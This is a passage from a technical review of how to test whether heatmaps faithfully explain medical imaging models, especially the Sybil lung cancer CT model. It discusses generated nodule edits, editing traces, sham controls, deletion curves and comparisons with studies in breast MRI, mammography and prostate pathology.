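|---|---|---|
| Zero-padding | The nodule's effect grows | The original score returns |
| Faulty blending or trimming | No change | The score stays below the original |
| Patterns learned in training | No change | The original score returns |

The second experiment should include nodules from deep in the lung for comparison, because the generator may slightly weaken every nodule. If the results suggest that training is the cause, inserting smooth and spiculated nodules of the same size at the pleura would show whether Sybil has learned the lymph-node pattern or discounts every nodule there.

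An easier first step requires no new edits, because the removal test has already measured the effect of each annotated nodule in the scans that Sobieski and colleagues analysed. Comparing nodules of similar size and type at different distances from the pleura would show whether real nodules also lose their effect near the edge of the lung.

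## Whether an edited scan looks ordinary to the model

Removal and insertion tests credit the whole change in score to the nodule. But an edit can also leave traces, such as a faint seam or tissue that is slightly too smooth, and the model may respond to those:

measured change = effect of the nodule + effect of the traces

A single edit measures only the combined effect of removing the nodule and leaving editing traces. If the edit lowers Sybil's logit by 2, the nodule's removal may account for the whole drop, or for only 0.5 of it, with the traces accounting for the other 1.5.

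Retraining on altered scans avoids this problem, but it tests a different model. Sobieski and colleagues keep the original model and try to make the edits so realistic that traces of editing don't matter. Much of their evidence comes from radiologists who looked at the edits. Critics reply that a network may pick up patterns that radiologists can't see.

Sybil responds to fine image texture. In *Exploring the impact of acquisition and reconstruction parameters* (2024), researchers used the raw X-ray data from 169 low-dose scans to reconstruct each scan in six ways, with three levels of sharpness and two slice thicknesses. Each patient's lungs were the same in all six versions, but Sybil's risk scores varied. However, the reconstruction settings affected the entire scan, while an edit changes only a small patch.

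### Deletion and insertion curves

The same dispute arose earlier over heatmaps of ordinary images. According to *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025), deletion and insertion curves are the most popular tests of a heatmap's faithfulness. For a deletion curve, the researcher replaces parts of the image in order from hottest to coolest and records the model's confidence at each step. The score is the area under the curve, and lower is better.

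Suppose a model's confidence is 0.9 on the full image and 0.3 after the whole image is removed. With one heatmap setting the order of removal, confidence falls to 0.4 after a quarter of the image is removed and to 0.3 after half, then stays there. With another, it falls to 0.8 after a quarter, 0.7 after half and 0.5 after three quarters. The areas under the two confidence curves are 0.40 and 0.65, so the first heatmap scores better because its area is lower.

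An insertion curve starts from a blank image and restores the parts with the highest attribution first, so a larger area under the curve is better. Unlike a nodule insertion test, it adds nothing from another image.

Both curves depend on the values used to fill in the missing parts of the image. For example, a model might output 2A + B, where A and B are the brightness of two regions. If A is 6 and B is 10, the output is 22.

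| Fill | Output after replacing A | Output after replacing B | Region that seems more important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 10 | 12 | A |
| Grey (5) | 20 | 17 | B |

The model is linear, so neither fill can make it behave abnormally. The results differ because the image is compared with a different reference for each fill. Picard and colleagues prove that the best attribution method for a linear model can change with the fill. They also compared more than 15 attribution methods on a standard photograph classifier using 11 fills, and the ranking by deletion score depended heavily on the fill.

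The insertion ranking was more stable, but for the bad reason that about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything the network had been trained on, since the curve begins with a blank image. Most of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal.

Picard and colleagues also found a trade-off between the standard fills. Fills that removed more information produced stranger images, measured by how far the network's internal features for the edited image were from those for the nearest training image.

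They argue that generated fills have a different fault, which is that the information the model relies on stays in the image whichever part is masked. Their example is a model that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If someone masks the snow, the generator paints more snow, and if someone masks the dog, it paints snow there too.

This is mostly harmless in a nodule removal test, since any emphysema around the nodule should stay in the scan. But it is a serious problem when a researcher uses the same generator to test the background, because replacing emphysema with emphysema would leave the score unchanged even if the score depended entirely on emphysema.

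### Black patches in breast MRI

A breast MRI study, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, September 2026), shows how much damage a crude fill can do. The study used 1,022 images, each of one breast, to train and test a transformer that classifies them as no lesion, benign or malignant. The transformer divides each slice into patches and uses attention to combine them.

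They calculated deletion curves using four ways of removing a patch. The first two replaced it with black or white, whose values were outside the range of the test images. The third replaced it with the darkest value in each image. The fourth, attention masking, made the network's attention skip the patch.

| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
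| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the image | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM was barely better than removing patches at random, and HiResCAM was slightly worse. With attention masking, both were clearly better than random.

Grad-CAM's score hardly changed from row to row, but the random score did, because black patches lowered the network's confidence wherever they were placed. The value of 0.355 is close to 0.33, the average confidence of a three-class network that gives the same output for every image. Under attention masking, confidence fell much less when random patches were missing, so most of the loss with black patches came from the patches themselves and not from the missing tissue.

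The choice of replacement can thus determine whether a heatmap seems to contain any information about the model. Poolpol and colleagues also conclude that the ranking of methods depends on the replacement. This is less certain for the top two methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, because their scores differed by no more than 0.01 under any replacement, well within the margin of error. The study used one network, which was right on only 57% of 116 test images.

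If blacking out part of a CT scan had the same effect on Sybil, the score would change wherever the blacked-out region was, and a removal test would exaggerate or hide the nodule's effect. Sybil's encoder can't use attention masking because its filters need a value for every voxel. The region therefore has to be filled with something, and generated lung tissue is a far better choice than black.

### Traces that radiologists miss

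Networks can be trained to detect edits in lung scans accurately. Zingarini and colleagues gave a detector the location of each possible edit and tested whether it could tell edited tissue from real tissue. When trained only on ordinary synthetic images, it was right about half the time. After training on edited lung scans, it was right more than 90% of the time, even when a different generator had made the edits.

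*Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports a blinded test in which a radiologist correctly classified 72.3% of ultrasound, MRI, CT and X-ray images as real or fake, while a detector correctly classified 89.8%. The fakes were entire synthetic images, which contain much more evidence for a detector to use than one small edited patch.

These results show that the traces exist, but not that Sybil responds to them. Its developers trained it to predict cancer on unedited scans, so its training did not reward detecting edits. It could respond to them only by accident, for instance if an overly smooth patch resembled something it associates with low risk.

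In *HexMIL*, Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) trained several networks on scans edited by one generator and tested them on scans edited by others. Their own detector had an average AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.66 for an 18-layer 3D ResNet, the same type of network as Sybil's encoder. They attribute the poor results of such networks to the small size of the edits relative to the whole scan. If a network like Sybil's struggles to find edits even when trained to, the traces probably don't have an overwhelming effect on Sybil. But the test required each network to recognise edits from an unfamiliar generator, which is harder than reacting to edits from a familiar one.

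Removals may also leave weaker traces than insertions. Pontorno and colleagues note that an earlier detector worked well on inserted nodules but poorly on removed ones, because the fill looked so much like healthy tissue.

### The radiologists' judgements

To test removal, Sobieski and colleagues showed two radiologists 40 small blocks of lung, 20 of them real and 20 with a nodule replaced by generated tissue. The radiologists were right 57% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing.

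The study was too small to show that the radiologists were guessing. If each radiologist judged all 40 blocks, there were 80 judgements and about 46 were correct, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 47% to 68% for their accuracy. If there were only 40 judgements, the interval is 42% to 71%. If their true accuracy was 60%, even a study with 80 independent judgements would fail to detect that they did better than chance nearly two times in three.

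The radiologists also tended to answer "real", which Sobieski and colleagues take as a further sign of quality. But this tendency makes the accuracy harder to interpret. A radiologist who spots three obvious fakes and calls the other 37 blocks real gets 23 out of 40 right, or 57.5%. The same figure could come from random guessing on uniformly good fills or from a few clear failures among many good ones. The number of fakes each radiologist caught would help distinguish these two cases.

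The way images are shown also affects how well a reader can spot synthetic nodules. In *Controllable Lung Nodule Synthesis via Histogram-Regularized Latent Diffusion Models* (2026), a radiologist judged 50 real and 50 synthetic nodules and was right 66% of the time. Accuracy fell to 56% when the radiologist saw nodules within the full lung volume. Sobieski and colleagues made their test fairly demanding by putting the possible edit at the centre of each block and leaving real tissue around it for comparison.

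The choice of noise level 0.3 for insertion is based on 110 pairs of original and inserted nodules. The radiologists checked for changes in the nodule's structure, its signs of malignancy and how well it fitted its surroundings.

Each of the 11 levels had only ten pairs. Even if all ten at level 0.3 were flawless, the true rate of visible flaws could be as high as 31%, or 17% if each radiologist's opinion counts separately. The best of 11 levels also tends to be one that scored well partly by chance. Ten pairs are enough to rule out levels that fail badly, but they are weak evidence that about 200,000 insertions look ordinary, especially near the pleura, where blending is hardest.

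### Reconstruction errors

Sobieski and colleagues also measured how well their generator restores missing tissue. They masked random blobs in 3,226 blocks, used the generator to fill them, and compared the results with the originals.

| Fill | Distance between sets of images (lower is better) | Average error in HU (lower is better) | Structural similarity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant average density | 5.06 | 379 | 0.29 |
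| Lung-DDPM | 14.37 | 236 | 0.66 |
| MAISI-v2 | 0.49 | 147 | 0.68 |
| Their diffusion bridge | 0.04 | 66 | 0.60 |

The first measure compares real and filled slices using the features of a separate network trained on radiology images. The diffusion bridge did much better on this measure and on average error. An error of 66 HU is small compared with the change of more than 800 HU when healthy lung replaces a solid nodule.

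It scored lower than two other generators on structural similarity, which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. This may not be a fault, because CT grain is random and a fill with the right amount of grain in different places would score lower. But the lower score could also mean that the fine texture is wrong, which matters for a model whose scores vary with image sharpness.

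The comparison favours the diffusion bridge because Sobieski and colleagues trained it for this task but had to adapt the other two generators to fill holes. The random blobs mostly covered ordinary tissue, so the errors may be larger where a nodule has distorted the tissue around it. Nobody can measure the error there directly, because no scan exists of the same lung without the nodule.

### Repeat runs and crude fills

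The generator starts from random noise, so each run produces a slightly different fill. Sobieski and colleagues ran the removal test five times on the iLDCT scans, and the attributions hardly changed. They conclude that this minimises the risk that artefacts explain the results.

Repeat runs measure noise but not bias. If the generator always made tissue slightly too smooth, and this always lowered Sybil's logit by 0.5, all five runs would contain the same error and still agree. The result does rule out that the attributions depend on the chance details of one fill.

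Sobieski and colleagues then replaced the nodules with four crude fills: the average density of the whole image, the average outside the mask, the median, and a fixed value for lung tissue. The attributions varied orders of magnitude more, on average, across these four fills than across the five runs of the generator. The researchers take this as evidence that crude fills are unreliable and that their generator's fills are stable.

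This comparison is unfair because it sets the spread between four different fills against the spread between repeats of a single fill. Each crude fill always gives the same values, so five repeats of it would have zero spread, and by that standard it would be more stable than the generator. A fair test would compare the attributions from several good generators, such as the diffusion bridge and MAISI-v2. If those attributions agreed closely, a trace specific to one generator would be unlikely to explain them.

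The crude fills show that Sybil is sensitive to what replaces a nodule, as the breast MRI network was to its black patches. Some of the variation probably comes from the fills' densities. An average that includes muscle and bone is denser than healthy lung, so a ball filled with it could look like a hazy nodule.

### Rough masks and large nodules

Even a perfect generator can only replace what the mask covers. If one of LUNA25's spherical masks leaves a nodule's spikes pointing at a patch of healthy lung, or cuts through a blood vessel, the edited scan could be unlike any real one even if every generated voxel looks normal. The iLDCT results are more trustworthy on this point because they use exact outlines.

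Sobieski and colleagues suggest training the generator on larger blocks so that it handles unusually large nodules better. These nodules are rare, but they often matter most to a patient's risk, so the edits are least reliable where the effects are likely to be largest. A fill that still contains dense tissue would make the nodule's effect look too small, while a strange-looking fill could raise or lower the score.

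### Sham edits

A more direct check is to measure the effect of the traces on the model itself. In a sham edit, the researcher runs the same procedure on healthy tissue, without adding or removing a nodule. If the traces have the same effect in both places, subtracting the sham effect leaves the effect of the nodule:

corrected removal effect = f(scan with sham edit) − f(scan without the nodule)

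Suppose the logit is −1 for the original scan, −3 without the nodule and −1.2 after the sham edit. The uncorrected effect is 2, the traces account for 0.2, and the corrected effect is 1.8.

Sobieski and colleagues ran a partial version of this control. They used their generator to replace random lung regions that contained no annotated nodules and that Sybil's attention map did not highlight. The effects were tightly concentrated around zero. They present this as evidence that only a few regions influence Sybil. It is also their best answer to critics of the edits, because it measures Sybil's response, whereas the reader study measures a radiologist's. If generated tissue generally lowered the score, these edits should have lowered it too.

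The control is partial for two reasons. It avoided regions with high attention, where the attention branch would pass on the strongest signal from a trace. And if the nodules were still in the scan, they could have masked the effect of traces on the max-pooling branch. Suppose a feature reaches 8 at the nodule, 3 at a generated patch and 1 in normal lung. With the nodule present, the sham edit has no effect because the maximum stays at 8. When the generated patch replaces the nodule, the maximum falls to 3 instead of 1, so the nodule's effect looks smaller than it is. Researchers should therefore repeat the sham edits on the nodule-free version of each scan, in regions matched to the nodules in size, shape and location.

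Koser and colleagues used matched sham edits in their tests of question-answering models. For artificial nodules, the sham added the same noise in the same place without changing the underlying density, and no model's score rose consistently. For artificial pneumothoraces, in which air outside the lung has made it collapse, the sham alone shifted the scores of four models. Without this control, MedGemma 1.5 would have seemed to detect pneumothoraces. The pneumothorax edits covered 5% to 35% of a lung, far more than a nodule does, so a sham test on small nodules isn't enough to rule out an effect for large ones.

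They also removed real nodules by copying healthy lung from elsewhere in the same scan, which avoids generated texture. A control edit of the same shape at a nodule-free site changed no model's AUC by more than 0.02. Removing the nodules lowered the AUC of one model, NV-Reason-CT, from 0.88 to 0.60 on one of the two datasets, so traces of editing can't explain that drop. Trying this method on Sybil would be useful because copied tissue and generated tissue should leave different traces. If removing nodules had the same effect with both methods, the nodule would be the likely cause.

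The random-region control used only the removal procedure, so insertion needs its own sham control. When Koser and colleagues transplanted real nodules, they also transplanted nodule-free lung from the same donor, cut to the same shape. Sobieski and colleagues could run the same kind of control at noise level 0.3 and subtract its effect from each nodule's insertion effect.

### Putting the nodule back and training a detector

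Removing a nodule and reinserting it is a useful control throughout the lung, not only at the pleura. The method has to blend the nodule back in, because pasting the exact original voxels would restore the original scan. Even if the model's risk score returns to its starting value, two errors may have cancelled out. If it doesn't, the test can't show whether the blending changed the nodule or left traces. The reinserted nodule also covers the generated fill, so this control checks insertion but not removal.

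Researchers could also train a classifier to tell edited scans from untouched ones. They should train it on sham edits, or it could succeed just by detecting whether there is a nodule. The untouched scans also need the same resampling and file processing as the edited ones. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) warns that such classifiers often learn differences in compression or resolution instead of signs of editing, and transfer poorly to other generators.

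If a capable classifier couldn't tell edited scans from untouched ones after extensive training, that would be strong evidence that the edits look ordinary to any network. But given the results of Zingarini and colleagues, it would probably succeed, and that wouldn't show whether Sybil responds to the same traces. It would be more useful to train a simple classifier on the features from Sybil's own encoder. If that classifier couldn't separate sham-edited scans from untouched ones, the traces would probably be too weak to affect Sybil's score. If it could, researchers would still need the sham edits to measure how much the traces change the score.

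## Whether heatmaps and nodule edits measure the same thing

Even a flawless edit can give a different result from a heatmap without either being wrong. In the earlier scan with two redundant nodules, removing nodule A alone doesn't change the logit, adding it to the nodule-free scan raises the logit by 2, and its Shapley value is 1. A researcher who checks a heatmap of Shapley values by removing A will expect the logit to fall by 1, but no single edit of this scan changes it by that amount.

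### One nodule, several correct answers

Heatmaps and nodule edits can disagree even when a scan has only one nodule. Suppose a researcher gradually fades the nodule into healthy lung. The model's logit stays at −1 until the nodule has lost half its density, then falls steadily to −3 as the rest disappears. If the researcher instead blacks out the nodule, the logit is −2.

| Method | What it measures | Result |
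|---|---|---|
| Removal test | Fall in the logit when healthy lung replaces the nodule | 2 |
| Gradient | Rate of change when the nodule becomes slightly brighter | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from healthy lung | Total rise between healthy lung and the nodule | 2 |
| Integrated gradients from a black hole | Total rise between a black hole and the nodule | 1 |
| Attention map | The weight of the nodule's cell in the average | Anything from 0 to 1 |

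All of these can be correct for the same model and the same nodule.

An audit of mammography heatmaps, *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), uses three methods to explain the same logit. Integrated gradients starts from a black image and takes 64 to 512 steps, and the target is for the attributions to sum to within 5% of the change in the logit. Occlusion blurs a 12.5-millimetre window, moves it across the breast in 6-millimetre steps and records the drop in the logit at each position. Grad-CAM uses no reference image, and its cells are about 6 millimetres wide. Occlusion is the closest of the three to a nodule removal test, because it changes one region and runs the model again.

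The methods also treat signs differently. Attention weights are never negative, and Grad-CAM discards its negative values. *Grad-CAM* (2016), the paper that introduced the method, justifies this by showing that keeping the negative values raised the localization error from 60% to 75% on a standard set of photographs. That is a good reason to discard them if the map is meant to find an object, but not if it is meant to explain a risk score.

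Poolpol and colleagues had the same problem when they compared attention maps with gradient-based maps of breast MRI. Attention maps do not distinguish between "benign" and "malignant", so they also made versions of the gradient-based maps that ignored signs and averaged over all classes.

### When an attribution of zero is misleading

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some of these mismatches are unavoidable. Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

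- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its output on the reference.
- Linearity: if the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular version of Shapley values, are complete and linear. For methods with these two properties, a theorem shows that someone who knows only a feature's attribution cannot reliably do better than random guessing at how the output responds to small changes in that feature from its present value. This is because a flexible enough class of models, such as neural networks, includes a model for every combination of attribution and response.

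A variant of the two-nodule example shows how an attribution of zero can mislead. Suppose the logit is −3 with neither nodule, −1 with either one alone and −3 with both, perhaps because several nodules together look more like an old infection. Nodule A raises the logit by 2 if it is added first and lowers it by 2 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0. Nodule B's is also 0, so the heatmap is blank. Yet removing either nodule from the scan with both raises the logit by 2, which multiplies the predicted odds of cancer by more than seven.

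Some researchers do draw the conclusion that this example rules out. For instance, Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival result.

The theorem is about the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets and checked whether attributions predicted the effect of raising or lowering one feature by up to 10% of its range. On images, SHAP, integrated gradients, plain gradients and LIME did about as well as guessing.

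Those features were single pixels, however, and the changes were small. A nodule edit replaces thousands of voxels at once with their reference values. If a scan has one nodule and the reference is the same scan without it, then by completeness the nodule's Shapley value equals its removal effect. The theorem therefore does not count against SHNAP, the removal method from the audit of Sybil. It does apply to voxel-by-voxel maps that are made with a black reference and used to predict how the score responds to other changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model directly on the changes of interest, as editing tests do.

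### Replacing what Sybil's attention map highlights

The only direct evidence on Sybil concerns its attention maps. Sobieski and colleagues extended their removal method from nodules to any part of the scan, as generalized SHNAP (gSHNAP). They applied a cut-off to Sybil's attention map to isolate a few separate regions of high attention. Their generator then replaced each region with the content it estimated to be most likely there, and Sybil scored the scan with different combinations of regions replaced. As with nodules, this gives one effect for each region and one interaction for each pair.

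Some regions that affected the score were not nodules:

- In one scan with five high-attention regions, the largest effect came from what looked like the metal snaps of a hospital gown, pressed between the patient and the scanner table.
- In the same scan, a cross-section of the jaw lowered the risk. Sobieski and colleagues suggest that Sybil treated it as a large benign nodule.
- In a patient without cancer, two ECG electrodes on the skin of the chest together accounted for 50% of the predicted risk.
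- In two other patients, the score depended on a goitre (an enlarged thyroid gland) and on a metal object behind the back.

For comparison with the electrodes' effect, halving a risk of 20% lowers the logit by about 0.8. The patient's lungs and everything else outside the two masks stayed the same.

A comparison with radiologists' outlines would have penalized the attention map for highlighting a gown snap. But the edit shows that the risk score did depend on the snap, so the map, though implausible, was accurate and revealed a fault in the model.

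The map correctly identified the jaw as influential, but it would have highlighted the jaw in the same way if the jaw had raised the risk instead of lowering it. The jaw was not an isolated case. Sobieski and colleagues found that negative contributions were more prominent among high-attention regions than among nodules. A doctor who reads the bright areas as reasons for a high score will sometimes mistake a region that lowered the score for one that raised it.

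### How strong the electrode result is

Sobieski and colleagues think Sybil has learned to associate electrodes with serious illness. They call such shortcuts unacceptable in a deployed model. The removal result supports the claim that this patient's score depended on the two regions, but it does not establish that Sybil learned this association.

The edit itself needs checking first, because the radiologists who judged the generator saw patches of lung, not patches of skin with air on one side. If the generator draws the skin slightly wrong, Sybil may be responding to that error. Replacing the same two patches of skin in patients without electrodes would measure the effect of the editing.

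To test whether the problem is general, a researcher could then insert the electrodes on the chests in other patients' scans and see whether Sybil's scores rise. If they do, electrodes are enough to raise the score in those patients. If they don't, the electrodes may have mattered only in combination with something else in the first patient's scan.

Testing the explanation about serious illness would require counting how often electrodes appear in the NLST training scans of people with and without cancer. If they were equally common in both groups, the scans would contain no such association for Sybil to learn, and a simpler explanation would be more likely, such as that small dense objects on the skin resemble dense nodules.

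The audit also doesn't measure how often Sybil depends on objects outside the body. Sobieski and colleagues report that attention often highlighted regions that affected the score and did not overlap with nodules, but they describe only a few artefacts. These cases establish that the dependence can occur, but a hospital couldn't use them to estimate how many of its scans are affected.

### Regions the attention map may have missed

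A heatmap can highlight regions that don't matter or miss regions that do. The gSHNAP edits test directly for the first fault, because they start from the highlighted regions and measure whether each one matters. They can't detect the second, because they never change regions the heatmap didn't highlight.

The only evidence on this is the random-region control, in which edits outside the nodules and the high-attention regions had almost no effect. But if few regions influence Sybil, as Sobieski and colleagues conclude, random sampling is unlikely to find the influential ones that are dark on the attention map. Suppose the lungs contain 1,000 possible regions, and six of them influence Sybil but are dark on the map. A researcher who replaces 20 random regions has an 89% chance of hitting none of the six. In that case, the effects would cluster around zero, as they would if the map highlighted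 every influential region.

The control also covered only the lungs, and the snaps, electrodes, jaw, goitre and metal object were all outside them. If the attention map had failed to highlight the electrodes, no random region could have revealed them. This matters especially for Sybil, because its max-pooling branch can respond to an object without any attention on it.

A much better test would be to sweep the whole scan systematically, replacing each block once. A scan that covers 35 by 35 by 32 centimetres contains about 650 blocks that are 4 centimetres wide. The sweep would therefore take about 650 runs each of the generator and Sybil, far fewer than the 200,000 insertions that Sobieski and colleagues have already made. It would catch another pair of electrodes, but it would still miss redundant regions, and replacing emphysema with generated emphysema would have no effect.

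The cut-off also limits the test because it reduces the attention map to regions that are either included or excluded, so the attention weights themselves go untested. Nobody has reported whether the regions with the most attention also have the largest effects.

### How to compare a heatmap with edits

A full comparison would use the same regions for the heatmap and the edits, and it would have four steps:

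1. Fix the regions before looking at the heatmap. They should include nodules, ordinary lung, and areas outside the lungs, and they should be no smaller than a cell of the heatmap.
2. Add up the heatmap's values in each region. The heatmap must explain the same output that the edits will measure, such as Sybil's base hazard.
3. Replace each region with generated tissue, several times with different random noise, and average the change in the logit. Subtract the effect of a matched sham edit.
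4. Compare the two lists in terms of ranking, sign and misses.

Suppose a scan gives these results for four regions:

| Region | Attribution | Edit effect (logits) | Rank by attribution | Rank by signed effect | Rank by size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small nodule | 0.50 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Large nodule | 0.30 | 1.2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Jaw | 0.15 | −0.4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Ordinary lung | 0.05 | 0.0 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

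Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Its formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of regions and d is the difference between a region's two ranks. With signed effects, the squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. With the sizes of the effects, they add up to 6, and ρ = 0.4.

The appropriate correlation depends on the attribution method. An attention map shows that a region affected the prediction but not in which direction, so it should be compared with the absolute size of the edit effects, which gives a correlation of 0.4. A method that gives signed values should be compared with the signed effects. Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero, and doing the same to the edit effects raises the correlation to 0.74. The researcher has to choose among the three comparisons before seeing the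 results, because choosing afterward could make the same heatmap look mediocre or quite good.

The correlation also doesn't show which regions the heatmap got wrong. Suppose a region counts as highlighted if its attribution is above 0.25, an even share among four regions, and as important if its effect is larger than 0.2 in either direction. The heatmap then has one hit (the large nodule), one false alarm (the small nodule) and one miss (the jaw). If the sign of an attribution is meant to show the direction of the effect, the jaw's positive attribution also has the wrong sign. In practice, the spread of the sham effects should determine the threshold for importance.

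A correlation across four regions in one patient is weak evidence, because a random heatmap would reach 0.6 or more in 5 of the 24 possible orderings of the regions, or 21% of the time. Averaging over patients solves this. With four regions in each of 100 patients, a random heatmap's average correlation would fall within about 0.11 of zero 95% of the time.

Larger regions tend to contain more heat and to have a larger effect when replaced, so even a uniform heatmap could correlate with the edits. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* addresses a similar problem by comparing the heat per pixel inside a tumour with the heat per pixel in the rest of the breast. Dividing both the heat and the edit effect by the region's volume would correct for region size here, as would choosing regions of equal size.

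For integrated gradients, the researcher can also use the same reference as the nodule edits by starting from the edited scan, with generated tissue in every region, instead of a black image. The attributions are then in logits and add up to the effect of replacing all the regions together, so the researcher can compare their sizes, as well as their ranks, with the effects of the edits.

### The missing study on lung CT

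No published study appears to have compared Grad-CAM or integrated gradients heatmaps with the effects of nodule edits in a CT-based lung cancer model, though several have made similar comparisons.

Panboonyuen (2026), in *Seeing Isn’t Always Believing*, applied Grad-CAM to five networks that classify lung CT images as normal, benign or malignant, using the same public collection of 1,190 images as Poudel and Veksler. The paper defines a faithfulness score as the fall in the network's confidence after masking the highlighted pixels in proportion to their heat, but it reports no values for this score and relies on a visual reading of ten images. Its summary says Grad-CAM is much less faithful for the one transformer in the study, yet it describes the transformer's maps in the ten images as the most precise. Both statements could be true, since precision is about location, but readers can't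 check this without the scores.

Other researchers treat the heatmap itself as proof. *A computationally frugal open-source foundation model for thoracic disease detection* (2025) presents a lung cancer screening model and says its Grad-CAM maps make it possible to validate that predictions rest on clinically relevant features. The researchers also tried Grad-CAM for other diseases, but they found those maps ambiguous and showed only the ones for nodules. This was cautious, but it means readers see the maps most likely to look right. Replacing the highlighted nodules would have tested whether the predictions depend on them.

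The nearest study with integrated gradients used lung CT for a different task. In *Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography*, Brocki, Marchadour and colleagues (2022) trained a network to recognise, with 99.4% accuracy, whether a patient had received contrast dye, which brightens the blood vessels. They masked pixels in order of importance, once starting with the most important and once with the least, and measured the gap between the two accuracy curves. A good heatmap should produce a large gap. They also compared each heatmap with the areas that an expert would use.

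| Method | Gap, signed values | Gap, absolute values | Match with expert areas (AUC), signed | Match with expert areas (AUC), absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Plain gradient | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.92 |

With signed values, integrated gradients did no better than random numbers. Accuracy fell quickly even when the masking began with the most negative pixels, which should have been evidence against the network's answer. Brocki and colleagues conclude that these pixels supported the answer. The sign of an attribution therefore doesn't reliably show whether a pixel counts for or against the network's answer, even for a method whose signs have a clear mathematical meaning.

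The fill may have contributed to this. Brocki and colleagues used black pixels for scans with dye and white pixels for scans without it, so the fill itself pushed the network towards the wrong answer. In a nodule removal test, the equivalent would be replacing benign nodules with something that looks like cancer.

In their results, the methods also rank differently on the two standards. With absolute values, integrated gradients had the smallest gap of the seven methods but tied for third in matching the expert's areas.

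*Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis* (2020) replaced diseased areas in mammograms with realistic generated tissue, which lowered a classifier's AUC from 0.89 to 0.86. It also introduced an attribution method based on such edits and reports that the resulting maps are more tightly focused than Grad-CAM's. How tightly a map is focused doesn't show whether the areas Grad-CAM highlights are the ones whose replacement changes the output, which is the comparison that matters here.

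The original Grad-CAM paper made that comparison on 2,510 photographs of everyday objects, using occlusion instead of realistic edits. The average rank correlation between the Grad-CAM map and the occlusion map was 0.254, compared with 0.168 to 0.220 for earlier methods. *Grad-CAM* presents this as evidence that the method is more faithful than those methods. It may be, but 0.254 is still a low correlation. Roughly speaking, for two randomly chosen places in a photograph, the hotter one would also have the larger occlusion effect a little under 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

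Some of the gap probably arises because occlusion maps include regions that lower the score, while Grad-CAM sets those regions to zero. The occlusion map also depends on window size, so it isn't a fixed standard. The researchers tried windows from 10 to 90 pixels wide and preferred 35 because the map looked both sharp and smooth.

### Heatmaps and occlusion in prostate tissue

In the closest medical example, *Beyond Occlusion*, Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025) studied a network that detects cancer in small tiles cut from microscope images of prostate biopsies. Their laboratory already used occlusion to explain the network, and earlier research had found that the resulting maps made sense to pathologists. But occlusion took 27 minutes for a slide of 1,499 tiles, so the team looked for a faster method that would give similar maps.

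Krebs and colleagues tested four methods on 87 biopsies from ten patients. Three belong to the Grad-CAM family: HiResCAM, GradCAM++, and Grad-CAM's forerunner CAM, which multiplies each feature in each cell by the feature's weight in the network's final layer. The fourth, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the score backwards through the network and divides it up at each layer. They measured how much of each map's heat overlapped with the occlusion map's, how much fell inside a pathologist's outlines, and how fast the network's score dropped as they removed the hottest 10% to 50% of the pixels.

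HiResCAM's maps consistently agreed well with the occlusion maps, while CAM's agreed less well. In the removal test, however, all three methods from the Grad-CAM family beat occlusion, and CAM beat HiResCAM once a large share of the pixels had been removed. So a map's agreement with occlusion was a poor guide to how well it did in the removal test, even though both tests hide parts of the image and rerun the network.

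The network applies max pooling just before its final layer, which may explain this, though Krebs and colleagues do not test it. Suppose a tile has two cancerous glands, one feature is 6 at gland A, 5 at gland B and 0 elsewhere, and the score is the feature's maximum, 6.

| Method | Gland A | Gland B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (fall in the score after hiding the gland) | 6 − 5 = 1 | 0 |
| HiResCAM | 6 | 0 |
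| CAM | 6 | 5 |

Occlusion and HiResCAM both leave gland B dark, because hiding B or changing it slightly doesn't affect the score while A is there. CAM marks both glands. If a researcher removes pixels in CAM's order, A and B go first and the score drops to 0. In HiResCAM's or occlusion's order, A goes first, but B has no more heat than the background, so it may stay in the image for a long time and keep the score at 5.

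All three maps are accurate. HiResCAM agrees with occlusion because both describe the image as it is, with both glands present, while CAM also shows what would matter if A were gone. This explanation is incomplete, because GradCAM++ agreed with occlusion much better than CAM did but performed about as well as CAM in the removal test. Still, Sybil also has a max-pooling branch, so the same pattern is likely whenever a patient has more than one suspicious nodule.

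A pathologist then reviewed the CAM and HiResCAM maps for all the biopsies without seeing the occlusion maps. He found that both methods highlighted known patterns of cancer, but HiResCAM gave many more false positives, and only CAM also marked tissue that counted against cancer. Krebs and colleagues chose HiResCAM overall, though CAM would have been more useful to someone who needed to know what had lowered a score.

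The study has gaps as a template for testing lung heatmaps. Occlusion hides tissue instead of replacing it with something realistic. Measuring shared heat also doesn't show whether the two maps rank regions in the same order or agree on which ones lower the score. The study also includes only ten patients, although their biopsies contain thousands of tiles.

### What follows from agreement and disagreement

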